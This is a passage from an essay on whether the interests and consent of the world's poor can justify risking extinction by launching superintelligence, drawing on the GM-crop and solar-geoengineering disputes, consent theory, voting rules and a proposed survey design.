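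Governments also have interests of their own. A ministry that asks for data centres, technology transfer and a share of the mineral trade may be right that everyone will benefit, but officials, universities and local companies would receive most of the money first. A woman who digs cobalt by hand might prefer a higher price for the ore. Benefits can also be uneven between countries. In 2025, 52 African countries announced a $60 billion AI fund, and Premium Times reports warnings that the money could go mainly to the best-connected economies.

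A more serious problem follows from Abungu and colleagues' argument about dictatorship. Most of these governments demand access to AI on behalf of their people, but a government can also use AI against its people. Greater access for Uganda's government could mean better clinics or closer surveillance of the opposition, and someone who relies on that government's account of what Ugandans want would not learn which to expect.

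Still, only states can pass laws, sign treaties and refuse to sell minerals on poor people's behalf. Voters in Nigeria, India, Kenya and South Africa can also remove their leaders, but they have no such power over the boards of AI companies or philosophers in Oxford. Dar told the Security Council that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". If governments in the Global South stepped aside because they represent the poor badly, a handful of companies and other governments would make those decisions alone.

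The General Assembly is the most equal of these bodies, but it gives equal votes to states, not people. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. This protects small countries from large ones, but it also means a majority of states can represent a minority of the world's people.

Malawi has a vote there too. Its government has the authority to back a treaty to delay superintelligence without first asking people like Esnart, as it does with other treaties. She could vote against the government over that decision at the next general election, but that is due in 2030, and she will probably have died of kidney disease by then.

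## What happened when the poor were invoked for other risky technologies?

Nobody knows how Malawian voters would judge a treaty on superintelligence, but people also invoked the poor in two older disputes about risky technologies. A seed company, and later a group of scientists, argued that the poor needed genetically modified (GM) crops. Some climate researchers argue that duties to the poor are a reason to research solar geoengineering, or cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away from it. We can compare both claims with what governments and ordinary people in poorer countries said and, for GM crops, with what millions of farmers did.

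### Selling seed in the name of the hungry

In 1998, when many Europeans objected to GM food, the American company Monsanto ran newspaper advertisements in Europe that presented the technology as a way to feed the hungry. Monbiot (1998) reported in *Monsanto Sells Hunger* that Monsanto's consultants had also invited prominent African academics and politicians to sign a statement called "Let the Harvest Begin". The statement described slowing the acceptance of biotechnology as "a luxury our hungry world cannot afford". People who call worry about AI a privilege of the rich make much the same argument.

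That June, 23 delegates from 19 African countries signed a reply while in Rome to negotiate over plant genetic resources at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. They objected that Monsanto was using "the image of the poor and hungry from our countries" to push a technology that was unsafe, bad for the environment and of no economic benefit to them. They were particularly worried about who would control the seed. Many African farmers replant part of each harvest. Monsanto took American farmers to court for doing so, and it was buying a company with a patent on seed that could be planted only once.

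The delegates had a better claim to speak for Africans than Monsanto did, because their governments had sent them to negotiate on this subject. But they were officials, four of them from Ethiopia, and their statement cites no farmers. They predicted that GM crops would undermine Africa's ability to feed itself. That prediction is about people's interests, and it needs as much evidence as Monsanto's promise. One of their fears did not come true, since Monsanto pledged in 1999 not to sell the single-use seed.

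One of the signatories, Tewolde Egziabher of Ethiopia, was also the senior negotiator for developing countries in talks on trade in GM products. The Independent reported that these countries wanted the United States to ship GM food separately from other food and to ask for their consent first. They were asking for a right to refuse GM food, which a country could want even if it later chose to accept the food.

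More than 100 Nobel laureates invoked the poor in a similar way when they signed Support Precision Agriculture's *Laureates Letter Supporting Precision Agriculture (GMOs)* (2016), which told the environmental group Greenpeace to stop campaigning against GM crops, especially Golden Rice. Scientists had engineered this rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year and, according to the letter, causes one to two million preventable deaths. The laureates asked how many poor people must die "before we consider this a 'crime against humanity'".

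EcoWatch's *Greenpeace to Nobel Laureates* reports Greenpeace's answer that Golden Rice had "failed as a solution". No country was growing it commercially after more than two decades of research, so Greenpeace said nobody could be blocking it. The laureates accused Greenpeace of supporting the destruction of field trials, and they could reply that campaigners had helped cause the delay.

The letter's death toll was probably too high. In *The Lancet Global Health*, Stevens and colleagues (2015) attributed about 106,000 child deaths in 2013 to vitamin A deficiency, roughly a tenth of the letter's lower figure. That many deaths is still a strong reason to want the rice, if it works. But overstating the deaths tenfold makes each year of delay look ten times as deadly, and estimates of the deaths that a slower AI timetable would cause can exaggerate the harm of delay in the same way.

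Neither side in this exchange reported what poor families wanted. After the Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in 2021, some farmers began planting it. A network of Filipino farmers and scientists joined Greenpeace in a legal challenge, and in 2024 an appeals court stopped the planting.

### What did juries of farmers decide?

In a citizens' jury, a small group of people hears witnesses for several days, questions them and gives a verdict. Organisers in India and Mali used this method to ask farmers about GM crops.

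The Indian jury, called Prajateerpu ("people's verdict" in Telugu), met in a village in Andhra Pradesh in the last week of June 2001. The state government had a plan, Vision 2020, to modernise farming, and Britain provided much of the state's aid. Wakeford and Singh write in *The people's vision* that the 19 jurors were mostly farmers who were Dalits (members of the castes once called untouchable) or belonged to indigenous groups. Over four days they cross-examined 13 witnesses, including biotechnology companies, state officials and development experts. They also watched videos of three possible futures for the state's farms, one based on Vision 2020, one on organic crops for export and one on local self-sufficiency.

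The jurors concluded that GM crops would do little to reduce malnutrition. In their verdict, printed in India Together's *Prajateerpu* (2001), they opposed GM crops "including Vitamin A rice & Bt cotton". They also opposed contract farming, machines that replace labourers, and a plan to cut the share of people living off the land from 70 to 40 percent. In a state of 76 million, that would have meant more than 20 million people leaving farming.

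The verdict embarrassed the British government, and its aid department complained about the report. Critics said the choice of jurors, witnesses and scenarios had biased the result. *Prajateerpu*, the full report (Pimbert and Wakeford, 2002), lists among the organisers the Andhra Pradesh Coalition in Defence of Diversity, which campaigned against GM cotton. The other organisers included two British research institutes, one of which was the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), where Pimbert worked.

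The organisers had taken precautions. A team from the University of Hyderabad oversaw the selection of jurors, and an independent panel checked the script for the videos. According to IIED, the organisers also invited the British aid department and the World Bank to oversee or observe the hearings, but neither accepted. The jury was still controversial six years later.

Even if the organisers were scrupulous, the jury's design makes its verdict on GM crops hard to interpret. The jurors considered these crops as part of a plan that would move millions of people off the land, and they rejected the whole plan. A farmer might oppose the plan and still want to try a pest-resistant seed on one field. A jury's verdict on AI would be just as hard to interpret if the jurors had to choose between a launch run by a few American companies and a future in which communities controlled their own technology.

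Mali's jury had firmer political backing. In January 2006, the regional assembly in Sikasso, the region that grows most of the country's cotton, convened 45 farmers to decide whether Mali should introduce GM cotton. *Mali's Farmers' Jury* explains that meetings in each district drew up the list of jurors, and a steering committee checked it against the selection criteria. An oversight panel invited 25 expert witnesses, including farmers from France and South Africa, but ten refused or could not come. If most of those ten supported GM crops, the jury heard a weaker case for them than it should have. According to IIED, seven local radio stations broadcast the hearings and the verdict live, so people across the region could judge the witnesses too.

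The jurors advised against GM cotton. Pimbert and Barry (2021), in *Let the people decide*, write that the government then decided not to introduce it. Pimbert helped organise both juries and is one of the main sources on them, so his account of their influence deserves some caution.

The farmers raised concerns that the appeal to hunger had left out. In a newspaper report that the campaign site GMWatch (2006) republished, one speaker asks why Malians should accept GM crops if rich farmers in northern countries don't want them. A young mother asks what use higher yields would be when farmers can't get a decent price for what they already grow. Her objection was about prices, not safety. Cotton prices were low partly because the United States subsidised its own growers, and better seed would not have changed that.

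### What did farmers do when they could buy the seed?

Bt cotton contains a gene from a soil bacterium that makes the plant poisonous to bollworms, the caterpillars that do the most damage to the crop. India approved it in March 2002, nine months after the jury in Andhra Pradesh had rejected it. By 2014 farmers, including those in Andhra Pradesh, were planting it on more than nine-tenths of the country's cotton land. In 2001, before the approval, officials found that farmers in Gujarat were already growing thousands of hectares of Bt cotton.

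The Independent cited a planned ban on GM soya in the southern Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul as evidence of growing resistance in developing countries. Farmers there planted GM seed smuggled from Argentina anyway, and by 2003 so much of the harvest was GM that the federal government let them sell it.

The Indian farmers seem to have chosen well, at least for some years. Jonas Kathage and Matin Qaim (2012) followed 533 cotton-growing households in four Indian states, including Andhra Pradesh, between 2002 and 2008. They compared the same households over time to avoid mistaking the skill of early adopters for an effect of the seed. Bt cotton raised yields per acre by 24 percent and profits by 50 percent.

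This is the strongest evidence against the jury's verdict, but it concerns somewhat different people. The farmers who bought the cotton seed had land and usually credit. A landless labourer or a woman growing millet for her family could be harmed by the changes the jurors feared without buying any cotton seed.

Buying the seed is also an imperfect sign of an informed preference. In Warangal, a cotton district of Andhra Pradesh, the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone (2007) found that farmers followed local fads, switching together from one brand to another without testing them first. As Bt seed spread, shops stopped stocking other kinds, so later buyers had less choice. Keshav Kranthi and Stone (2020) report that the benefits shrank as one kind of bollworm became resistant, and that farmers ended up spending more on insecticide than before Bt cotton arrived. They attribute much of the rise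 in India's yields to fertiliser and irrigation.

Burkina Faso introduced genetically modified (Bt) cotton in 2008. Yields rose, and most of the country's cotton farmers were soon growing it. But its fibres were shorter than those of the old varieties and sold for less, so the cotton companies began to withdraw the seed in 2015. These companies supplied seed to farmers on credit and bought their harvests, so they largely decided whether the crop was grown. The number of fields planted with it, high in 2014 and low by 2018, is therefore weak evidence of whether farmers wanted it.

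### Do duties to the poor support solar geoengineering?

The best-known method of solar geoengineering is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which could cool the planet within a year or so. Joshua Horton and David Keith argue that concern for the global poor makes research on solar geoengineering a duty.

Poor people suffer most from warming. Horton points out in *One Good Reason Why the Left Should Give Geoengineering a Second Look* that heat damages crops most in the Global South, that marginalised people often depend directly on local ecosystems, and that poor coastal communities can't easily move away from rising seas. Cutting emissions would do little for them in the next few decades, because the carbon dioxide already in the air will remain there. Climate models suggest that reflecting sunlight could reduce the harm quickly. Horton and Keith conclude that the countries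 most responsible for the warming should cut their emissions and also find out whether reflecting sunlight would work.

Like Bostrom's claim about the poor, this is an argument about interests. It supports studying the method rather than launching it, and researchers could still recommend against its use. Its weakest point is the prediction that poor people would benefit. Some early models suggested that reflecting sunlight could weaken the Indian monsoon, on which hundreds of millions of people depend. Keith and others answer that those studies assumed extreme conditions, such as using geoengineering to offset a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The geographer Mike Hulme doubts that the models can predict regional effects at all, and told Keith, "I would not bet a dollar on such results".

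Jane Flegal and Aarti Gupta criticise how advocates of solar geoengineering research use the idea of fairness. After interviewing climate experts and attending their meetings between 2014 and 2017, they found that advocates treated fairness as a technical question about who would gain and lose, which more research could answer. This leaves out who caused the problem and who gets to decide. It also puts the countries that emitted most of the carbon in charge of managing risks for the people they harmed.

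One of their examples shows how easily experts can attribute a preference to people who never expressed it. Small island states and other developing countries fought to include a 1.5 °C limit on warming in the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Some advocates reasoned that only solar geoengineering could plausibly keep warming below that limit, so these countries had implicitly asked for research on it. But many of these countries were asking for faster cuts in emissions, as two other researchers, Pablo Suarez and Maarten van Aalst, pointed out.

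In *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the 'Global Poor'*, the philosopher Marion Hourdequin argues that Horton and Keith consider how benefits and harms would be distributed but overlook fair procedures and respect for the people affected. She therefore wants researchers and governments to address from the outset how to govern climate engineering research.

These objections show only that correctly forecasting a farmer's harvest is not the same as getting her agreement. Horton and Keith may still be right about the effects.

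### Do the public and their governments agree?

In *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies*, Baum, Fritz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 30,284 adults in 30 countries and 19 languages about ten technologies, including three ways of reflecting sunlight and several ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. People in the Global South were more supportive of nine of the ten than people in the Global North. The exception was planting trees, which was the most popular option in both groups. On average across the southern countries, 61 percent wanted government support and funding for developing ways to reflect sunlight, compared with 45 percent in the north.

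Southern respondents were less concerned than northern ones about side effects and threats to nature, but more concerned that reflecting sunlight would distribute risks unequally between rich and poor countries and weaken efforts to cut emissions. Asking only whether people supported the technology would not have revealed these last two concerns, which are close to Flegal and Gupta's objections.

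The higher support also doesn't seem to come from poverty. The southern respondents were eight years younger on average, and once Baum and colleagues allowed for the average age in each country, being in the Global South no longer made a significant difference. *Demographics shape public preferences for carbon dioxide removal and solar geoengineering interventions*, which uses the same survey, finds that older people were less supportive of every technology except the three based on forests, soils and marine ecosystems. Southern respondents were also more worried about climate change and more likely to have lived through a recent natural disaster.

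Most respondents knew little about any of the technologies except tree planting, and Baum and colleagues warn that some answers may be "pseudo-opinions", much like the answers of people who first hear of AI from a pollster.

African governments have taken a much more negative position. At their conference in Nairobi in July 2025, the continent's environment ministers declared their "unequivocal rejection" of solar geoengineering and called for an international agreement not to use it, according to SRM360's *African Ministers Reject SRM*. They had also called for such an agreement in 2023. In 2024, African countries and several allies, including Mexico, Fiji and Vanuatu, opposed a Swiss resolution on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly. In a commentary defending their position, Mulugetta and colleagues argue that even discussing the technology could help the fossil-fuel industry delay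 emissions cuts.

Experts disagree about whose view the ministers were expressing. Gupta, who helped start an academic campaign for such an agreement, told SRM360 that some of the countries most vulnerable to climate change were leading the opposition. Edward Parson, a law professor in California, replied that the statements largely repeated what a few campaign groups had been saying for 15 years. Two of these groups celebrated the text nearly two weeks before the ministers finished it. That suggests the campaigners influenced the wording, but the ministers may have adopted it because they agreed with it. Horton, who disagrees with the ministers, sees their statements as evidence of consistent opposition by African governments.

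The ministers and the public were also answering different questions. The ministers rejected the use of solar geoengineering but did not call for a ban on research, while Baum and colleagues measured support for research, small field trials and wider use together. A Kenyan could favour a field trial and agree with her minister that nobody should use the technology yet. She and the minister might still disagree about a moratorium, which was among the least popular policies in the survey in both the south and the north.

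Hosea Patrick, a political scientist who studies African views of geoengineering, told SRM360 that his preliminary findings pointed to unfamiliarity, mixed feelings and suspicion of Western motives. An advocate of research who quoted only the survey would leave out much of what Africans think, as would an opponent who quoted only the ministers.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

In both disputes, people cared about things that appeals to their poverty had left out. Malian farmers asked about prices, African delegates asked who controlled the seed, and survey respondents raised the issue of unequal risks between countries. Poor people may have similar questions about superintelligence. Besides her chances of being cured or killed, Esnart might want to know who would own the system and what her family would live on if it took over their work.

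The evidence from farmers' purchases applies to ordinary AI tools, such as those Tanzanian smallholders use to detect pests. It is much less relevant to superintelligence, because GM seed let people make separate choices and learn from them. One Indian farmer could plant Bt cotton while his neighbour waited to see how it performed, and both could change their minds the next year. Their choices were not entirely free, since pollen spreads between fields and other seed can disappear from the shops. But Mali could refuse GM cotton while Burkina Faso tried it, and Burkina Faso could give it up after seven years.

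Solar geoengineering is a closer comparison to launching superintelligence, because no country could opt out of a change to the whole atmosphere. But governments could start with small trials, release fewer particles if the rains failed, or stop altogether. Stopping suddenly would be dangerous because the suppressed warming would return within years, but people would still be alive to respond.

If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Even if Malawi refused to host the computers and Esnart refused to use the system, they would face the same risk as the engineers who switched it on.

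## Can some people's willingness justify a risk imposed on everyone?

The evidence from polls, boats and wells doesn't show that poor people would accept more risk from AI. But suppose Esnart changes her mind and tells the interviewer that a one-in-five chance of extinction is worth it, and most people who live on less than $3 a day agree with her in a careful survey. Her healthy neighbour still says no. The engineers can't launch a superintelligence for Esnart alone, so acting on her answer would also risk her neighbour's life.

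### Whose consent covers whom?

A doctor needs the patient's agreement even when the doctor is sure he knows best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how this requirement replaced an older trust in doctors' judgement during the twentieth century. For research, the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, states that "the voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential".

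Consent lets a person give up a protection that belongs to her. A patient can agree to an operation that has a one-in-five chance of killing her, but she can't agree to it for the woman in the next bed. Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and heart surgery leaves this out, because his patient decides only for herself. Launching superintelligence would be more like operating on eight billion people at once, including many who feel well and some who have refused. Doctors may operate without consent on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die before she woke up, but most people are able to give or refuse consent.

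A research project at Stockholm University proposes that a person's attitude to risk shows how much she values what a right protects, and so affects the strength of her right against that risk. If so, Esnart would have a weaker complaint about the launch than her neighbour, whose complaint would be as strong as before.

### What if everyone can refuse?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thinks the company may be risking.

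But if every passenger has the right to stop the taxi, every person on Earth has the right to stop the engineers, and out of eight billion people someone is bound to refuse. The same rule would also forbid ordinary activities like driving, which carry a small risk of harming others, and the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out that human society would be impossible without them.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent is the wrong model for risks that people share. Giving everyone a veto is unrealistic, and without one people cannot opt out, so he thinks it is misleading to call the result informed consent. He added that an engineering firm often can't tell exactly who its project will affect. His most important objection was that asking for consent presents people with a finished proposal, when they should have helped work out the alternatives.

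We know whom extinction from superintelligence would affect, but people are still asked to respond to a finished proposal. Esnart's interviewer offers her only the launch or three more years with failing kidneys. She might prefer that somebody pay for dialysis while the engineers keep working on safety.

One remedy would be to let people veto only risks above a certain size. *Risk Ethics* objects that nobody has proposed a credible way to set such a limit, and that a sensible one would have to depend on the benefits. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, is more hopeful that a rights-based ethics can determine which risks are acceptable. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development. If each new model carried that risk, humanity would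 probably be extinct after 35 releases.

Hansson has also proposed a test for shared risks that does not require a veto. Under this test, a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person exposed to it. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone benefits from roads. The engineers would therefore have to show that the launch was a good bet for each person, not just for Esnart or for people on average.

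The risk the test permits depends on what people stand to gain. If only length of life counts and medicine improves modestly, Esnart gains at any risk up to 90 percent, but a grandchild who would live 75 more years instead of 55 loses if the risk is above 27 percent. If everyone would get 1,400 years, even a newborn who would otherwise live 80 years gains at any risk up to 94 percent.

In the second case the launch is in everyone's interest at almost any risk, so there is no need to mention the poor. Their having less to lose matters only if other people would lose from the launch, and then it is a reason to ask those people for a sacrifice. Governments ask for sacrifices when they tax the rich to help the poor. But risking someone's life for another person's benefit is much harder to justify than taking their money, and the losers here would include Esnart's neighbour and grandchildren,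 who are as poor as she is.

### Consent that people never actually gave

When scientists or governments can't ask everyone for explicit consent, they sometimes use a substitute. Pak-Hang Wong discusses two such substitutes in *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), a paper about plans to cool the planet.

Implied consent means inferring that people agree to something from what they do in similar situations. Someone might argue that people who ride motorcycle taxis or use chatbots have shown that they accept dangerous technology. Wong objects that this inference requires an objective way to tell which risks are similar, and that people may apply different values when they shop than when they make political decisions. Relying on implied consent also lets experts announce that the public has consented without talking to them.

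Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under specified conditions, such as being fully rational. Someone could easily use Bostrom's formula to argue that, because a rational person who wanted as many good years as possible would accept the launch, we may proceed as if everyone had accepted it. But as Wong notes, people who would agree have not agreed. The argument depends on the values we give the imaginary person, and if those values justify the launch, her consent adds nothing. Real people also disagree about what makes a life or a society good. A person who cares only about the length and quality of her own life does not represent Esnart well.

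Wong doesn't conclude that everyone must explicitly agree. The kind of consent people consider necessary depends on the kind of democracy they believe in. Supporters of direct participation tend to want explicit consent, while supporters of representative democracy may be satisfied if people would accept the institutions that decide. He describes a proposal that decisions about geoengineering are legitimate if they are made by political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. No such institution exists for superintelligence, since even the UN General Assembly represents states rather than people.

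Wong also cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's point that consent normally can't justify some things, such as slavery. Someone who thinks humanity's survival isn't only the concern of people alive today could say the same about a gamble with extinction.

### How the rule decides the result

Häggström responds to the veto problem by asking for collective consent. His 2025 paper calls for elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and an electorate that understands it, and says we currently have neither. In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he admits that requiring everyone's consent may be too much, since it would amount to a ban, so he asks for "consent from a solid majority of the world's population". He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent.

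Bostrom can calculate what is in people's interests without their consent, but anyone who cites his calculation as a reason to launch has to say who may make that decision. Häggström himself makes a claim about other people's preferences when he predicts that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He may well be right, but he cites no survey.

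A majority vote is one way to combine people's views, and other ways give very different results. Suppose five people would accept risks of at most 0.1, 1, 2, 10 and 50 percent, respectively.

| Rule | Highest risk permitted | If the most willing person would accept 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must agree | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Four out of five must agree | 1% | 1% |
| A majority must agree (the median) | 2% | 2% |
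| Take the average (the mean) | 12.6% | 20.6% |

The same five people permit 126 times as much risk under one rule as under another. If the most willing person becomes even more willing, only the average changes. Averaging therefore gives people a reason to exaggerate. Someone who wants an early launch can raise the limit by claiming that she would accept any risk, which would not help her in a majority vote.

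The average threshold is nevertheless the risk at which a launch would leave everyone's total expected years of life unchanged, as long as success would give everyone the same number of years. Suppose that Esnart has three years left, her neighbour has 20, and each would have 30 after a success. Their thresholds are 90 and 33 percent, which average about 62 percent. If the engineers launch at a risk of 60 percent, each woman has an expected 12 years left. Esnart gains nine years and her neighbour loses eight, so the total rises by one year, and someone who looks only at the total would launch.

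In a majority vote, the influence of the poor depends on their number. Even if all the extremely poor, about a tenth of humanity, went from being cautious to accepting any risk, the highest risk a majority would accept would rise only to the limit of the person who was previously more willing than 60 percent of humanity. If everyone living on less than $8.30 a day, nearly half of humanity, wanted a launch, it would pass with support from only about one in ten of the rest.

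A prioritarian might count poor people's votes more than once. If the most willing of the five people is poor and has three votes, the majority limit rises from 2 to 10 percent. If the most cautious person is the poor one instead, the limit falls to 1 percent.

All these rules assume that people know how large the risk is. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes someone who has checked a revolver and says he knows it's empty. If a friend then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no. Hansson adds that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger. So a voter who would accept a known 2 percent risk of extinction has not thereby agreed to a launch when 2 percent is only an estimate by the company's engineers.

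A majority vote also doesn't mean that the minority consents. Democracies often impose risks on people who voted against them, but the losers can usually campaign to reverse the decision, which they couldn't do after extinction. Still, having no rule may be worse than having an imperfect one. If any of the five people could launch alone, the risk could be as high as the 50 percent that the most willing of them accepts.

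### Does a choice made out of need count in full?

Some people would accept a high risk because their lives are hard, which might be a reason to give their willingness less weight. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if having few options has shaped it. Jon Elster's example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which nearly half of the widowers but only 2.5 percent of the widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Sen did not believe the widows were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had apparently felt no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to see it as a wrong.

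These examples suggest that poverty could make people too cautious about AI. Someone who has learned to want little will see less point in gambling for a long and healthy life. But hardship can also make people fatalistic, and they may then accept a risk because they think their choices make no difference. So even if we knew a poor person's preference was adaptive, we could not tell whether to adjust her threshold up or down.

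Esnart's willingness need not be distorted. She knows she has about three years left, and she prefers a chance of a cure. With better options she would choose differently, but so would most people. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader warns against treating poor people's choices as a sign that they can't think for themselves. A woman who puts up with something bad may be trading it for something she needs more. Khader thinks some preferences do conflict with a person's basic well-being and would probably change under better conditions. But she wants outsiders to find this out by talking with the person instead of assuming they know better, and to work on improving the conditions.

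Esnart was in the same circumstances when she said no and when she later said yes, so it would be convenient but inconsistent for opponents of a launch to take her no at face value and dismiss her yes as desperation.

Her choice can be reasonable and still reflect badly on someone who uses it as a justification. Dialysis would lower the highest risk worth accepting for her from 90 to 50 percent. If a rich government could pay for her dialysis but didn't, and then cited her desperation as a reason to let its companies launch, it would be exploiting a problem it could have solved.

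The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child won't come home unless his parents pay, and that they should therefore pay. A family friend could decently give the parents the same advice, but the kidnapper can't, because he is the reason the child won't come home otherwise. A rich government is less guilty than the kidnapper, since it did not cause Esnart's disease. But when it says that only superintelligence will save her, that is true partly because of its own choices. Bostrom can make the argument with less embarrassment because he can't fund Malawi's hospitals, and Esnart has no reason to be embarrassed if she makes it herself.

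Refusing to exploit someone can also leave her worse off. If nobody will pay for dialysis, calling off the launch for fear of exploiting Esnart takes away her only chance. People defend sweatshops similarly, arguing that the workers' alternatives are worse. The defence has some force when a deal affects only those who make it, but a launch would also endanger billions of people who had not agreed to it.

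### Delay is imposed too

Supporters of a launch can raise the same question about delay. Esnart hasn't agreed to wait, and she will probably be dead if the delay lasts much longer than three years. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. If anyone may veto a decision likely to shorten her life, the neighbour can veto a launch and Esnart can veto a delay, which leaves no permissible option.

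Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would kill 8,000 people on average. About that many people now die every 68 minutes. If a successful launch would immediately prevent all deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save more lives than would be lost during that year.

While the risk of extinction is high, a year of safety work could easily save more lives than the 62 million lost by waiting. Cutting the risk from 20 to 18 percent would save 160 million lives on average. Once the risk was down to 5 percent, cutting it by a tenth in another year would save only 40 million on average, fewer than waiting would lose. These figures overstate the case for speed, because they assume that a launch would end all deaths immediately, which no launch would do. They also count all deaths equally, although most people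 who die in a given year are old and extinction would kill every child.

Comparing deaths in this way also assumes that causing a death is no worse than failing to prevent one. Philippa Foot argued against this assumption with the case of a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning. The driver may pass one other person who needs help, because the five would die if she stopped, but she may not drive over someone trapped on the road, even to save the five. On this view, the engineers who launch risk causing deaths, while those who wait fail to prevent deaths, which is easier to justify.

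James Rachels challenged the distinction between killing and letting die with an example of two men who each want a young cousin dead for an inheritance. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Both seem equally wicked, so Rachels concluded that the distinction does not matter in itself. One reply is that the men's motives are so vile that they hide a difference that matters in other cases. Most people think, for example, that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs.

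Even if Foot is right, a ban on superintelligence is more than a failure to help. A company that chooses not to build the system is like a driver who stays at home. A government that stops others from building it is more like someone who holds back a lifeguard, which is usually much worse than not attempting the rescue oneself. But we may hold back a lifeguard who is about to drive over people on the beach, so whether a ban is justified depends partly on whether the launch would wrong the people it endangers.

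The distinction between causing and allowing deaths would not justify waiting forever. If the risk of extinction fell to one in a billion, a launch would kill eight people on average, and few would think it right to let 62 million die every year to avoid that. The distinction means that the benefits of a launch must exceed its dangers by some margin, but philosophers don't agree on how large.

### Children and people not yet born

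About 2.4 billion people are under 18 and could not give valid consent even if someone asked them. Children make up roughly half of Malawi's population, a much larger share than in most rich countries. A worldwide vote of adults would therefore give Malawians less influence than their share of the world's population.

Parents can consent to a risky treatment for a child if it is in the child's interest. They have much less freedom to enter a child in medical research that won't benefit the child, and many countries allow only very small risks in such research. If Esnart answered for the grandson who would gain 20 years from a successful launch, and considered only length of life, she could accept a 20 percent risk. She would have to refuse at 30 percent, although the launch would still be worth the risk for her. An interviewer who asks her only once won't know whether she is answering for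 herself or for her grandson.

People who don't exist yet can't consent, and Wong notes that requiring their explicit consent would set an impossible condition. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that appeals to the consent or presumed consent of future generations are confused, and that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict heritable genetic changes. If he is right, opponents of a launch should not object that future people haven't agreed to it.

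They can object instead that extinction would prevent a vast number of lives worth living. This argument rests on the impersonal view and has nothing to do with consent. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that ten million billion people could still live on Earth. If all their lives count, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. Häggström thinks this reasoning has a lot of merit, but he no longer relies on it because he considers the danger to people alive today reason enough to act.

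## What study would show what the affected people prefer?

The survey in which most people living on less than $3 a day accept a one-in-five chance of extinction is imaginary. To find out what these people would say, researchers would have to reach those without phones, explain the gamble clearly, and give everyone time to think. Researchers have tried all of this in poor communities, on subjects such as cash transfers, natural gas and climate change.

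### What each view predicts

Researchers should first write down which results would count against each view, so that nobody can reinterpret the answers later to suit the theory they prefer. 3ie (2018), an organisation that supports evaluations of development projects, lists six predictions that researchers tested in an experiment on Tanzania's natural gas. One was that discussion would make people keener to save the revenue than to spend it.

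If the argument from having little to lose is right about what people want, a study should find that poorer, sicker and older people accept more risk, even when everyone is considering the same odds and benefits. If people assumed different odds, a poor woman might accept a launch because she thinks AI is safe, not because she has little to lose.

| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Poor, sick and old people have less to lose | Accepted risk rises with poverty, illness and age, even at the same stated odds and benefits |
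| Poor people are more hopeful about AI | Poor people accept more risk when they judge the odds for themselves, but not when the interviewer states them |
| Poor people doubt that the benefits will reach them | Poor people accept less risk, unless the interviewer tells them the benefits are certain to arrive |
| Family and community matter most | Accepted risk depends on whom a person would lose, and hardly on income |

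To separate these views, interviewers could tell a randomly chosen half of respondents what the odds are and how likely the benefits are to reach them. The other half would give their own estimates of both. People may quietly replace the stated odds with their own, so interviewers should also ask the first half what they believe.

Bostrom's formula also predicts that poverty should increase the risk people accept much more if success means 60 years of life than if it means 1,400. If poor respondents accept far more risk than comfortable ones in both cases, something besides having little to lose, such as a general taste for gambling, is probably affecting their answers.

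Researchers have to compare people in the same country, since a difference between Malawians and Americans could come from politics or the press. They also need to include poor people who are healthy and well-off people who are sick, to separate the effect of illness from that of poverty. If Esnart accepts a high risk and her equally poor but healthy neighbour doesn't, that supports the argument about the sick but not the argument about the poor.

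### Reaching people who are offline

If an online panel can reach 45 percent of a country's adults, and 60 percent of those want AI to go faster, then those supporters make up 27 percent of all adults. The panel can't reach the other 55 percent of adults, so national support could be anywhere from 27 percent, if none of them agree, to 82 percent, if all of them do. Interviewing a million people online instead of a thousand wouldn't narrow this range, because its width is the share of adults the panel can't reach.

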